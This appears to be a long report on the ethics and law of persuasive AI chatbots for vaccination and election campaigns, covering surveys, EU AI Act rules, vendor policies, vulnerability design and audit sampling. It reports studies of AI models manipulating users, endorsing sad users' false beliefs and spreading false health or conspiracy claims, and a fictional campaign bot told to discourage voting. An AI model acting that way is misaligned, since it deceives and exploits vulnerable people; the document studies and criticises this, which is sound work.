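A voter who reads this and asks about schools has agreed only to discuss schools with a partisan chatbot, not to receive weekly messages or let the campaign share his answers with other candidates. Ignoring the text isn't consent either. According to Campaigns & Elections, the texting firm Convos says its system honours opt-outs and can detect from context when someone wants the texts to stop. That is the right standard, because annoyed people may write "leave me alone" rather than the official opt-out word.

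### What voters and texting firms think

Voters dislike AI outreach even when it discloses that it's AI. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to name a political issue they cared about. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk to them. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign would use a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform people or change their minds. Participants rated their reactions on seven-point scales.

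| Reaction | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a person (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Outreach threatens their freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| They would avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| They think worse of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

People mainly saw persuasion as a threat to their freedom, whereas the use of AI did more to damage their view of the organisation. Yet they were about as willing to talk with the AI as with a person. They were reacting to a description, so they may feel differently after a real conversation. But their reactions show why a campaign might be tempted to hide its use of AI, because it could start about as many conversations without damaging its reputation.

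The firms that sell political texting disagree about whether disclosure solves the problem. Convos encourages campaigns to mention the AI in the first text. Its co-founder Andrew Missey says that some people have longer and more meaningful conversations when they know, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. Josh Justice of Peerly, who objects to AI texting altogether, told Javaid that a disclaimer makes it "a lot better" but defeats the purpose. Nathan Rifkin, whose firm Scale to Win works for progressives, worries instead that the AI could give false information, or that someone could lead it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

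The evidence partly supports Missey. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, and in the survey, using AI didn't make people less willing to talk. But neither result suggests that voters approve. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says his clients are reluctant to go public about using the technology, partly because it's unclear how people will react to it. Disclosure also wouldn't prevent the mistakes that worry Rifkin.

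A vendor could have its software add a disclosure to every opening text, so that a campaign couldn't remove it. Encouraging campaigns to disclose isn't enough, since the candidates with the most to hide can decline.

### Disclosure laws

Lawmakers have mostly required sponsors to reveal that a chatbot is a machine.

| Place | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Article 50 of the AI Act: providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
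| California | Campaigns must say in their first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant | In force |
| North Dakota | The same | In force |
| New Jersey | Campaigns would have to disclose generative AI that gives voters election information | Still a proposal in July 2026 |

The entries for the three states are based on Javaid's July 2026 report. Since July 2019, California has also banned using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

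The state rules in the table cover campaigns, so a U.S. county health department would have to adopt a similar standard for itself. Article 50 covers vaccine chatbots as well as political ones. It makes an exception where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. That exception could apply to many chatbots on websites, but it is rarely obvious that a text from an unknown number comes from an AI.

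These laws are worth having even if labels don't reduce persuasion. People are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person, and the rule places very little burden on honest sponsors. But a campaign could comply with Article 50 and still tell its chatbot to hide that it was trying to win votes, just as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot hid that it was trying to win support for its policies.

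One proposal is to borrow from the European Union's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors and, where personal data determines who sees them, to explain the main reasons for the selection. According to the proposal, the regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require a chatbot to state its aim and the instructions behind it. Since a sponsor could misreport both, the proposal would make these disclosures legally binding and open to audit. An auditor would need the instructions that the software actually sends to the model, because the sponsor could publish a more flattering version.

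## Designing for vulnerable users

Disclosing a chatbot's aim protects only users who can act on that information. A mother may read the night before her daughter's vaccination that the health department wants children vaccinated, yet be too frightened to weigh what its chatbot tells her. Designers therefore have to consider who will use a chatbot and what state they may be in.

### Where vulnerability comes from

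Bioethicists have tended to think of vulnerability in one of two ways. Some say everybody is vulnerable, because all people can be hurt and depend on others. That is true, but it doesn't tell a designer what to do. Others single out groups that need extra care, such as the very sick. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, discuss an influential list of such groups in the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out ethical principles for research in the United States. They report two criticisms of this approach. Lists that cover only people who can't give informed consent miss other dangers, such as exploitation, and lists that grow to include nearly everyone no longer show what any particular person needs.

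The same three philosophers later developed a taxonomy based on the sources of vulnerability. As Jacobs explains, inherent sources are part of being human, such as having a body that can fall ill and needing affection. Situational sources come from a person's social, political, economic or physical circumstances, such as losing a job or living far from a clinic. Some situational vulnerability is pathogenic, meaning that a response meant to help has made things worse. For example, a carer may abuse a person with a cognitive disability who depends on them.

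Vulnerability can also be dispositional (only a potential) or occurrent (affecting the person now). A widower who lives alone is dispositionally vulnerable to a caller who befriends him for money. His vulnerability becomes occurrent if such a caller rings when he has had no visitors for a month. A campaign might know from its records that he lives alone, but it is likely to learn how he feels that night only by talking to him.

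To apply the taxonomy, a designer identifies the harm a person is exposed to, then its source, and then a safeguard that fits both.

### The pill bottle and the calorie counter

Jacobs applies the taxonomy to two imagined users of real products. Miriam is 88, lives alone and forgets her medicines. Her GlowCap, a pill bottle with a flashing cap, reminds her to take them. If she agrees, its maker can also send a record of her doses to relatives and doctors. But Miriam depends on her relatives, so she may find it hard to refuse. They could then use the missed doses to argue that she belongs in a nursing home. A device meant to keep her independent might leave her feeling more powerless, which would be a pathogenic vulnerability.

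Elisa is in her early twenties and has exercise bulimia, a compulsion to burn off calories through excessive exercise. She uses MyFitnessPal, an app that counts calories, awards badges and lets users compare their progress. These features help many people eat better, but they could encourage Elisa to eat less and exercise more. Jacobs cites research in which people with eating disorders said the app contributed to their symptoms.

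Jacobs draws two concerns from these cases. The first is that designers may neglect users' interests because they imagine an ideal user who resembles themselves. She raises this objection to the golden rule of persuasion, under which designers consider what they would accept themselves. A busy campaign worker might not mind a friendly text every evening, but she can't infer much from that about how the texts would affect someone with nobody else to talk to. Jacobs wants designers to learn about users' circumstances by talking to them, but concedes that good methods for this are scarce, especially for people who struggle to say what they need.

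She is also concerned about users' autonomy, which she would protect by asking for separate consent to the goal, the persuasive techniques, the kinds of contact, and the use of data. She draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who thinks people should get a small amount of relevant information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. For example, an app for cutting down on alcohol would ask whether it may send up to five texts a day, and the user could answer "yes", "no" or "more info".

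A designer can ask what could harm a voter, and why, without agreeing with the campaign, but can't use Jacobs's approach to decide whether the campaign should try to win someone's vote.

### How people respond to machines

Research on human-machine communication helps explain why chatbots might affect vulnerable people differently from leaflets. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes B. J. Fogg's argument that people respond socially to computers that display a personality, emotions or a social role. This response is automatic, so praise from a machine can influence people even when they know it is a machine. Someone with little company may find a chatbot's attention especially hard to give up.

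People may also take a machine to be impartial. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, a set of studies with 1,668 participants, found that people see artificial agents as having no goals or intentions. They think more about how such an agent does something than about why, and its messages persuaded them more when they were about how to do something rather than why. Users who don't think about why a chatbot is giving advice may also not consider who is paying for it.

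Not everyone trusts machines more than people. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which 1,502 US adults read health advice from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT, and trusted the human nurse more. A user may consider a chatbot less competent than a nurse but still believe it has no reason to mislead anyone.

Many people confide in chatbots. In March 2026, KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reported that 41% of people who had used AI for their health had uploaded personal medical information, though 77% of the public worried about the privacy of such information. PBS reports that some people turned to AI for health advice because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person, or because a doctor or other provider had dismissed them. But people who confide in a chatbot may still dislike it already having information about them. Rowe's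 *The AI doc will see you, if that’s OK with you* describes a study in which patients found a health chatbot more intrusive if it had their medical history and chatted with them in a familiar way.

Jacobs adds that machines don't get tired, discouraged or frustrated, and that they can reach people in places a human persuader couldn't enter, such as a bedroom. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT play a robot taking an elderly patient to physiotherapy. In the researchers' script, the patient refused twice, complained of knee pain and finally suspected flu. In the basic version, ChatGPT answered each refusal by asking what was wrong and offering to make the session easier. It suggested postponing only when the patient mentioned flu. A good human carer might do the same for a patient who needs exercise, but a voter who has said no twice should be left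 alone.

A chatbot that frightens a widower into changing his vote has no friendship or reputation to lose, whereas a neighbour who did the same would have to face him afterwards and might feel ashamed. The chatbot's sponsor does have a reputation, but outsiders don't see a private conversation unless the user shares it.

### Conversational tone and false health advice

A friendly tone can make people trust bad advice. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this on 477 adults, using a health chatbot designed to give false information. One of its claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). The more conversational version greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing (newspaper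 account in Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, 2026).

People trusted this version more. Its tone weakened their assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of human judgement but, according to Век, didn't make the chatbot seem more accurate or objective. A reviewer therefore can't rule out this effect by asking users whether the chatbot seemed impartial.

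The researchers also tested ways of prompting people to check the information. A small warning icon made no difference. People who clicked a button to verify the claims found them less credible, but when clicking was optional, only 61 of 122 people clicked. Those who chose to check may have been more suspicious from the start, so the optional button may look more effective than it is.

The experiment used a scripted conversation and tested only false answers. It also didn't study frightened or lonely people separately, so it can't show whether tone affects them more.

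Training a chatbot to sound warm may make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to be warmer and found that the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, particularly when the users sounded sad.

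*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth makes chatbots less factual and reliable. In one comparison, a DeepSeek model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 82% to 59% after training on warm conversations, but it fell to 55% after similar training without the added warmth, so retraining itself may cause some of the damage. But maths accuracy doesn't measure whether a model gives in to a sad user. A designer can test that by having one imaginary user state a vaccine myth calmly and another state it in distress. Both should get the same correction, though the wording can be gentler for the distressed user.

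### Chatbot users and vaccine myths

People who often ask chatbots about health are more likely to believe some vaccine myths. In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 US adults whether measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines have been proven to cause autism. The table gives the share who said this false claim was definitely or probably true. The figures on trusted providers come from KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026).

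| Group | Believe or lean towards the myth | Comparison group | Believe or lean towards the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for health advice at least weekly | 35% | Never use it for health | 20% |
| Use social media for health advice at least weekly | 37% | Never use it for health | 16% |
| Have no health provider they trust | 39% | Have one | 24% |
| Parents who skipped or delayed childhood vaccines | 57% | Parents who kept up to date | 30% |

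The link with AI remained after KFF accounted for age, race and ethnicity, education and party. But a poll shows only a correlation. Chatbots may have misled some people, or people who already doubted vaccines may have turned to chatbots. Distrust of doctors could also lead people both to doubt vaccines and to use chatbots. ChatGPT answered correctly about autism in CHIBE's test, which is slight evidence against the first explanation, but one informal test can't show what millions of users were told.

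Regular users of health chatbots are more likely than non-users to arrive with false beliefs. Whatever the cause, a vaccine chatbot has to handle those beliefs well. At least half of adults were also unsure about each of the four myths in the poll, answering "probably true" or "probably false". They may benefit most from a good answer, but a bad one could also sway them.

### Four users

A frightened parent whose daughter has an HPV vaccine appointment in the morning has just read about a girl who collapsed after the injection. She could panic and cancel, leaving her daughter unprotected, or a chatbot could pressure her into going ahead without answering her question. She is inherently vulnerable because she fears for her child, and situationally vulnerable because the clinic is closed. The chatbot should first answer her question, explaining that teenagers sometimes faint after injections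 and that sitting down for 15 minutes afterwards helps prevent falls. It should also give the figures for serious reactions, tell her how to reach a nurse, and say that she can move the appointment, without describing a cancer ward to frighten her into keeping it.

A lonely older voter may be glad to hear from anyone. Suppose an 82-year-old widower tells a campaign's chatbot about his late wife. He could vote to please something he thinks of as a friend, or reveal things he wouldn't want a campaign to know. The inherent source of his vulnerability is his need for company, and the situational source is his bereavement. The campaign can infer very little from his age alone. If he comes to rely on the messages and they stop the morning after the election, the campaign will have created a pathogenic vulnerability. The chatbot can express sympathy briefly, but it shouldn't pretend to miss him,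 prolong the conversation or ask for a donation. The campaign should delete what he said about his wife.

A first-time voter may not know when to register or what identification to bring, and a wrong answer could keep her from voting. She may also mistake a campaign's argument for neutral information. Her vulnerability is situational, since it comes from inexperience and will mostly disappear after an election or two. The chatbot should send her to the election office for the rules, whichever candidate she prefers, and clearly separate those rules from the campaign's arguments.

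Even a neutral voter-guide chatbot could leave vulnerable users too reliant on it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real. They did 21% better on average with an AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small and didn't concern ballots, but it is a good reason for a chatbot to show users where to find a candidate's voting record, so that they can look it up themselves next time.

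A person with health anxiety might ask a chatbot about heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccine 14 times in a week, with each answer calming him for an hour. His anxiety is an inherent source of vulnerability, and the chatbot's constant availability is a situational one. The chatbot can become a pathogenic source, meaning that it makes his vulnerability worse, because reassurance may keep the worry going. It should state the risk accurately, list the symptoms that need urgent care and suggest a clinician who can help with the worry itself. It shouldn't keep finding new ways to reassure him, but it must still respond to a new symptom because he could have heart inflammation.

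### The detection dilemma

To protect these four people, it seems the chatbot must detect that they are vulnerable, but the same information could help it exploit them. For example, a health department that can identify frightened mothers could offer them a talk with a nurse, or send them the stories most likely to frighten them into booking a vaccination.

A chatbot can exploit vulnerable users without anyone intending it to. If the software selects whichever replies produce the most vaccination bookings, and frightened mothers book more often after a story about a dying patient, it will send that story to more frightened mothers.

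Some evidence suggests that personal details help a chatbot persuade. In *Never say never*, 27 observers rated ChatGPT's physiotherapy dialogues as more persuasive when it had the patient's age and former job. However, the raters weren't the patients, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Personal data added very little persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments, but that average could hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people, and the researchers weren't trying to exploit anyone's weaknesses.

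Detecting vulnerable users is also error-prone. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 users have serious health anxiety. A detector that identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 400 anxious people and 950 others. Fewer than a third of the people flagged would have serious health anxiety, and the detector would miss 100 people who have it.

A message such as "I'm terrified" will affect a language model's reply even without the detector, so a designer can't avoid the dilemma by leaving the detector out. The message should affect the reply, because answering a frightened user with a cheerful booking link would be cruel.

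The best solution is to limit how the chatbot may respond to signs of distress. It may slow down, stop persuading or offer a person to talk to, but it may not persuade harder, use the distress to choose a more effective argument or add a label to the user's record. A sponsor could secretly break this rule, but reviewers can compare the chatbot's conversations with calm and distressed users and fail it if distressed users get more pressure.

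### Defaults, settings, people and exclusion

Safe defaults apply to everyone, so they largely avoid the problem of identifying vulnerable users. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. When the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory and allowed it to lie, it could increase belief substantially. Instructing it to provide only accurate information made it far less effective. Such an instruction helps protect gullible users. Other good defaults are to stop persuading after a refusal, avoid flattery and show a human contact from the start.

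Under these defaults, some parents who would have agreed after a third message won't vaccinate. No single default will suit everyone either, because a detailed list of side effects might reassure the frightened parent but make the anxious man worry again.

Settings let people choose for themselves. Elisa could turn off badges, and the anxious man could ask for short answers. But Jacobs admits that people often click "OK" without reading. A consent form can even create a pathogenic vulnerability if someone with little education can't understand it and feels inadequate. Some people can't easily leave a programme, such as an employee who would have to repay their employer for dropping out. Settings therefore work best when the defaults are already safe. Users should also be able to change settings by typing an ordinary request, because a frightened mother won't go looking for a menu at 2 a.m.

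Handing the conversation to a person is the best response when a user needs judgement or care. Kraaijeveld, van Heijster and colleagues (2025) helped design a virtual assistant that adapts to different types of users, working closely with people who might benefit from it. In *Should virtual assistants be used to help people in vulnerable positions*, they still argue that human contact should always be easy to reach, because a smaller group of struggling users can go unnoticed when most users are satisfied.

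A handover has to lead to someone the user can reach. In the March poll, KFF found that one in five people who used AI for health advice gave difficulty affording care as a major reason, rising to 32% of those with incomes below $40,000. Telling people who can't afford care to ask a doctor doesn't help much, so a health department should provide a free nurse line. Campaign volunteers want the user's vote too, so handing the widower over to one protects him only if the volunteer stops campaigning.

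It makes more sense for a vaccine chatbot to answer anxious parents' questions without trying to persuade them than to exclude them entirely. Rogers and her colleagues explain that excluding groups such as pregnant women and older people from medical research left doctors with too little information about how to treat them. Excluding anxious parents from the chatbot might similarly leave them with worse sources.

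Children are the clearest case for group-specific rules. KFF's *Health Information and Trust* describes a New York law that bars chatbots from flattering minors or posing as human to them. The law restricts how chatbots behave towards children without limiting children's access to information. Adults could also benefit from these protections.

### Is special protection paternalistic?

A retired union organiser might reasonably be insulted if a campaign's chatbot gave her simpler arguments because she was 80. Rogers and colleagues warn that labelling whole groups as vulnerable can stereotype them as unable to decide for themselves and then be used to justify controlling them. The objection is especially serious in politics. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, supposedly to ensure that voters were competent. A sponsor that decides which adults can handle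 a political argument makes a similar judgement, even if it means well.

This objection works against restrictions on users, but not against most restrictions on persuaders. If a campaign's chatbot isn't allowed to pretend to be the widower's friend, he can still hear the campaign's arguments, reject them and vote as he likes. The rule covers every voter, so nobody has to label him vulnerable. Jacobs cites Catriona Mackenzie's view that respecting people's autonomy can counter the powerlessness that often comes with vulnerability. For Miriam, that means she decides who sees her record and can change her mind without losing the reminders.

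The objection holds when a chatbot withholds information for someone's own good. If it doesn't mention serious vaccine reactions because a man seems anxious, it denies him information that other patients get. He can ask for less detail, but the sponsor shouldn't make that choice for him.

Treating everyone identically can be unfair too. Kraaijeveld and colleagues point out that digital assistants may remain unsuitable for people with very low literacy or few digital skills. Offering all users a plain-language version and a phone number helps these people without stigmatising them.

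### Which designs are acceptable

These judgements assume that the sponsor's aim is acceptable, its claims are accurate and it says who it is.

| Design | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers questions, stops persuading after a refusal and shows a human contact | Permissible | It protects people without having to identify them |
| Reminders whose number and recipients the user chooses | Permissible | They help with forgetfulness and leave the user in control |
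| A warm tone | Permissible with safeguards | It can help people talk, but the sponsor must test accuracy with distressed users and keep approval separate from their decisions |
| Responding to signs of distress | Permissible with safeguards | It may only reduce pressure or offer help, and must not add a label to the user's record |
| Selecting people or arguments by fear, grief or loneliness | Impermissible | It turns a weakness into a means of control, and EU law bans some forms of it |
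| Simulated friendship to win a vote | Impermissible | It exploits a need for company that has nothing to do with the candidate |
| Leaving out risks for anxious users | Impermissible | It denies them information they need for their own decision |

A harder case to judge is a health department chatbot that keeps older people company every day and also encourages them to get a flu shot. Both the companionship and the vaccine may do them good, but someone who depends on the chatbot may agree to the shot for fear of losing its company.

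The department could make this acceptable by using Jacobs's separate consents. People would choose the companionship and the vaccine messages independently, and refusing the messages wouldn't make the chatbot colder or less available. The department should also commit to running the service after the flu season, or warn people well before shutting it down. A campaign couldn't credibly offer the same arrangement, because it provides companionship to win votes and has little reason to continue after election day.

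## Reviewing a vaccination chatbot and a campaign chatbot

A reviewer should first check the law and the AI company's terms, because either can prohibit a chatbot that would pass every ethical test. Legality is not enough, though, because some manipulative designs are legal.

### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists banned practices, and its original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One of them concerns manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

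1. Someone puts the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to make people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or they have that effect.
4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

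Another ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm. The Commission doesn't count loneliness as a social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. A campaign chatbot that befriends an 82-year-old widower might therefore break this ban by exploiting his age, but not by exploiting his loneliness alone. The ban on manipulation might still apply. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public authorities.

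The ban on manipulation doesn't require intent. The Commission notes that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, so the ban suits language models better than Susser and colleagues' definition, which excludes unintended influence. Providers have a defence if the manipulation was incidental and they took suitable precautions. The Commission is fairly lenient about facts that a model invents by accident, but not in sensitive settings such as health and elections, so neither a vaccine chatbot nor a campaign chatbot can rely on that leniency.

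The harm condition permits some hidden influence. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply because the long-term benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. By the same reasoning, a health agency could probably use hidden pressure to increase HPV vaccination, since the vaccine benefits the child. An anti-vaccine group using identical techniques would be much more likely to break the law.

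It is less clear how the ban applies to elections. The Commission mainly considers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a chatbot could trick a voter into backing a candidate without causing any of these. European Partnership for Democracy complains in *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act* that the guidelines lack concrete election examples.

### Why the EU lists voting but not vaccination

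The AI Act also has a high-risk class for systems that are legal but must meet extra requirements, such as human oversight. Annex III of the Act includes systems meant to sway an election, a referendum or how people vote. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would put a candidate's persuasive chatbot in this class, along with an AI tool that asks voters for their views and recommends the closest candidate. An election office's neutral chatbot about voting times and places would be outside it. Trying to affect turnout also counts, and it makes no difference who runs the chatbot or whether it succeeds.

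The Commission's draft would leave out general assistants with sufficient safeguards, such as one that says it can't give voting advice. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy interprets the draft as including assistants without such safeguards and asks the Commission to say so more clearly in the final version, due by the end of 2026. This matters for ChatGPT and Claude, which have both recommended candidates to voters.

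The high-risk requirements for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. This gives a campaign vendor an incentive to launch before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone modifies them.

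*Recital 62*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that Annex III lists voting because of the risk of outside interference with the right to vote and of damage to democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't discuss vaccination, and nothing else in the annex covers persuading people about their health.

There are decent reasons to treat the two chatbots differently. A nurse asks for consent before giving a vaccine, but nobody checks a voter's understanding before she votes. Whoever wins an election also gains power over everyone, including the power to rewrite the rules on AI. But the high-risk list is hard to defend as a ranking of harms. A chatbot that scares thousands of parents away from the measles vaccine could lead to children's deaths, yet it would not be classed as high-risk, while an AI quiz that matches voters with town councillors would be. The Commission can add to the list under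 certain conditions, and large-scale persuasion about medical treatment seems a sensible addition.

The EU's regulation on political advertising also restricts how advertisers use personal data online. According to the European Commission, they may target people only with data collected directly from them and with their explicit consent. They may not build profiles from especially sensitive data or target anyone who is a year or more below voting age, and they must disclose any use of AI in the targeting. A campaign can follow these rules voluntarily even if the regulation doesn't cover chatbots.

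### What AI companies allow

A sponsor that rents a model must also follow the developer's terms, which can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its models to "manipulate or deceive people" and also ban political campaigning. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, also from OpenAI, rules out "public-facing campaign chatbots", automated campaign texts, and deciding which voter gets which message. Campaign staff may still use the models for research or to draft a speech that a person will deliver. The ban treats all parties alike, but it favours campaigns willing to use models with fewer safeguards.

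OpenAI has no similar ban on health persuasion, but a chatbot may not take high-stakes medical actions without human review, or give tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A vaccine chatbot could explain side effects, but a nurse should decide whether a particular girl with a severe allergy can have the vaccine.

Anthropic used to prohibit campaign content broadly, but its *Usage policy update* explains that this limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. The company now prohibits uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or involve voter and campaign targeting". An openly partisan chatbot on a candidate's website might be acceptable under that wording, but one that uses a voter file to choose its arguments probably isn't. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to businesses that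 build products on Claude. Claude's own answers about elections are meant to be accurate and impartial, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy also focused on deception. It forbade misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices if the purpose was to deceive. Companies can change such terms at any time, so a reviewer should record the version and date.

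### How many replies to audit

To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a chatbot's replies contain an error, an auditor needs to check about 300 randomly chosen replies and find no errors. If 1% of replies were wrong, the chance of 300 correct replies in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rule of three generalizes this: after *n* error-free replies, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. By that rule, the 50 error-free replies from Sehgal and colleagues' HPV chatbot show only that its error rate was probably below 6%.

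An auditor who demanded a perfect sample would often fail a good chatbot. A chatbot that makes a mistake in one reply out of 500 has a 55% chance of producing 300 replies without a mistake. The auditor can instead read more replies and tolerate an error or two.

| Errors found | Replies needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |

With 475 replies and one error allowed, the same chatbot would pass about 75% of the time. The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance, because extending the sample to 475 after finding an error in the first 300 replies gives the chatbot a second chance to pass. The claim of 95% confidence would then be false.

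Replies in the same conversation often share a mistake, so it is best to sample only one reply per conversation. If fact-checkers miss one error in five, finding no errors in 300 replies supports an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate, rather than 1%. If only 30 of the 300 replies were in Arabic, the error rate in Arabic could still be nearly 10%.

An error rate of 1% means 200 wrong replies in 20,000, which is too many if the errors are dangerous. For example, a chatbot might tell a parent to ignore a severe allergy. The auditor should write questions designed to trigger such errors and require 3,000 safe answers, which would put the failure rate on those questions below about 0.1%. Software can ask the questions, and a second model can do the first check of the answers.

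### The health agency's HPV chatbot

A fictional regional health agency in the EU wants to offer a chatbot about HPV vaccination to parents who haven't responded to their child's first invitation. The chatbot uses a rented OpenAI model, draws on the agency's leaflets, and works in the national language and Arabic. Its draft instructions tell it to persuade parents and to mention rare reactions only if they ask. The campaign discussed afterwards is also fictional, as are all the results for both.

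| Question | Evidence demanded | Decision | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the law and the supplier's terms allow it? | Full instructions and current terms | Yes, with a change | Nurses handle questions about a particular child's medical history |
| Is the aim justified? | Independent reviews of the vaccine | Yes | None |
| Do the instructions meet the guidelines? | The exact text sent to the model | No | Mention rare serious reactions without waiting for the question |
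| Are the replies accurate? | 475 audited replies in each language | Yes in the national language, no in Arabic | Keep the Arabic chat closed until it passes |
| Does it do more than a leaflet? | A randomised pilot | Not for vaccination | Remove the instruction to persuade |
| Do parents know its aim? | A short survey after the chat | Not all of them | State the aim beside the start button |
| Do distressed parents get more pressure? | 100 pairs of calm and distressed test conversations | Yes | Remove booking links from replies to distressed parents unless they ask |
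| Do parents accept the influence afterwards? | A follow-up survey | Mostly | Review the conversations of those who felt tricked |

The accuracy audit comes before the pilot because the pilot involves real parents. In the national language, the auditors find one error in 475 replies, which just meets the standard. In Arabic they find 14 errors, most of them in the number of doses. Closing the Arabic chat protects Arabic-speaking parents from those errors but leaves them with less help than other parents, so the agency has to give them a translated leaflet and a phone line with an interpreter while it fixes the problem.

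For the pilot, the agency randomly offers 4,000 families the chatbot and sends 4,000 others a leaflet. Both groups get the same number of reminders. The agency decides beforehand to keep the persuasive instructions only if the chatbot clearly leads to more vaccinations. Six months later, 480 children in the chatbot group have had the vaccine (12.0%), compared with 456 in the leaflet group (11.4%). The observed difference is 0.6 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.8 points in the leaflet's favour to 2.0 points in the chatbot's.

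Without the Arabic speakers' results, that finding covers only families who use the national language. It also doesn't prove that the chatbot is useless for persuasion, since even a gain of two percentage points would mean 80 more vaccinated children among 4,000 families. The agency could reasonably run a larger trial, but it can't justify the extra risks of a persuasive chatbot with a benefit it hasn't shown.

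The pilot does give the agency a reason to keep the chatbot in another form. In a survey, 71% of parents who had the chatbot could name both a common side effect and a rare serious one, compared with 58% of those who had the leaflet. The agency rewrites the instructions so that the chatbot answers questions and gives the agency's recommendation once, with reasons. The chatbot still favours vaccination, so it still has to disclose that aim. The agency also needs to repeat the accuracy audit, because the earlier one tested the chatbot under the old instructions.

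In the last step, the agency shows parents the instructions from the pilot and asks whether they are comfortable with how the chatbot tried to influence them. It contacts 1,000 users, and 400 answer. Of these, 340 are comfortable, 20 feel tricked and 40 aren't sure.

That is 85% approval among those who answered, but it would be 34% if everyone who didn't reply objected. Parents the chatbot persuaded may also approve of its methods because they now like the result. Answers from parents who still declined the vaccine are more informative for this reason, and the agency should report them separately. High approval doesn't justify a false claim. The survey is more useful for finding problems, so the agency asks the 20 parents for permission to read their conversations.

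### The campaign's texting chatbot

Lena Novak is standing for the regional parliament in June 2027. Her campaign has the phone numbers of 8,000 people who signed up for texts on her website, and a vendor offers another 22,000 from a data broker, with estimates of each person's income and likely party. The vendor's chatbot, which runs on an OpenAI model, is instructed to win votes for Novak and to tell her opponent's likely supporters that voting changes nothing.

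| Question | Evidence demanded | Decision | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the law and the supplier's terms allow it? | Current terms and the origin of every phone number | No | Use a model whose terms allow it, and delete the broker's data |
| Is the aim justified? | The vendor's measures of success | Winning votes, yes; lowering turnout, no | Delete the messages against voting and stop measuring their success |
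| Do the instructions meet the guidelines? | Staff and ordinary voters judge them with the candidates' names swapped | Not at first | Remove hints about the opponent's private life |
| Are the replies accurate? | 475 audited replies from the new model | No, then yes on a second audit | Require an approved source for every claim about the opponent |
| Does it do more than a leaflet? | A randomised comparison | Unclear | Withdraw the vendor's promise of 1,500 extra votes |
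| Do voters know whose chatbot it is? | The opening text and a recall survey | Yes | None |
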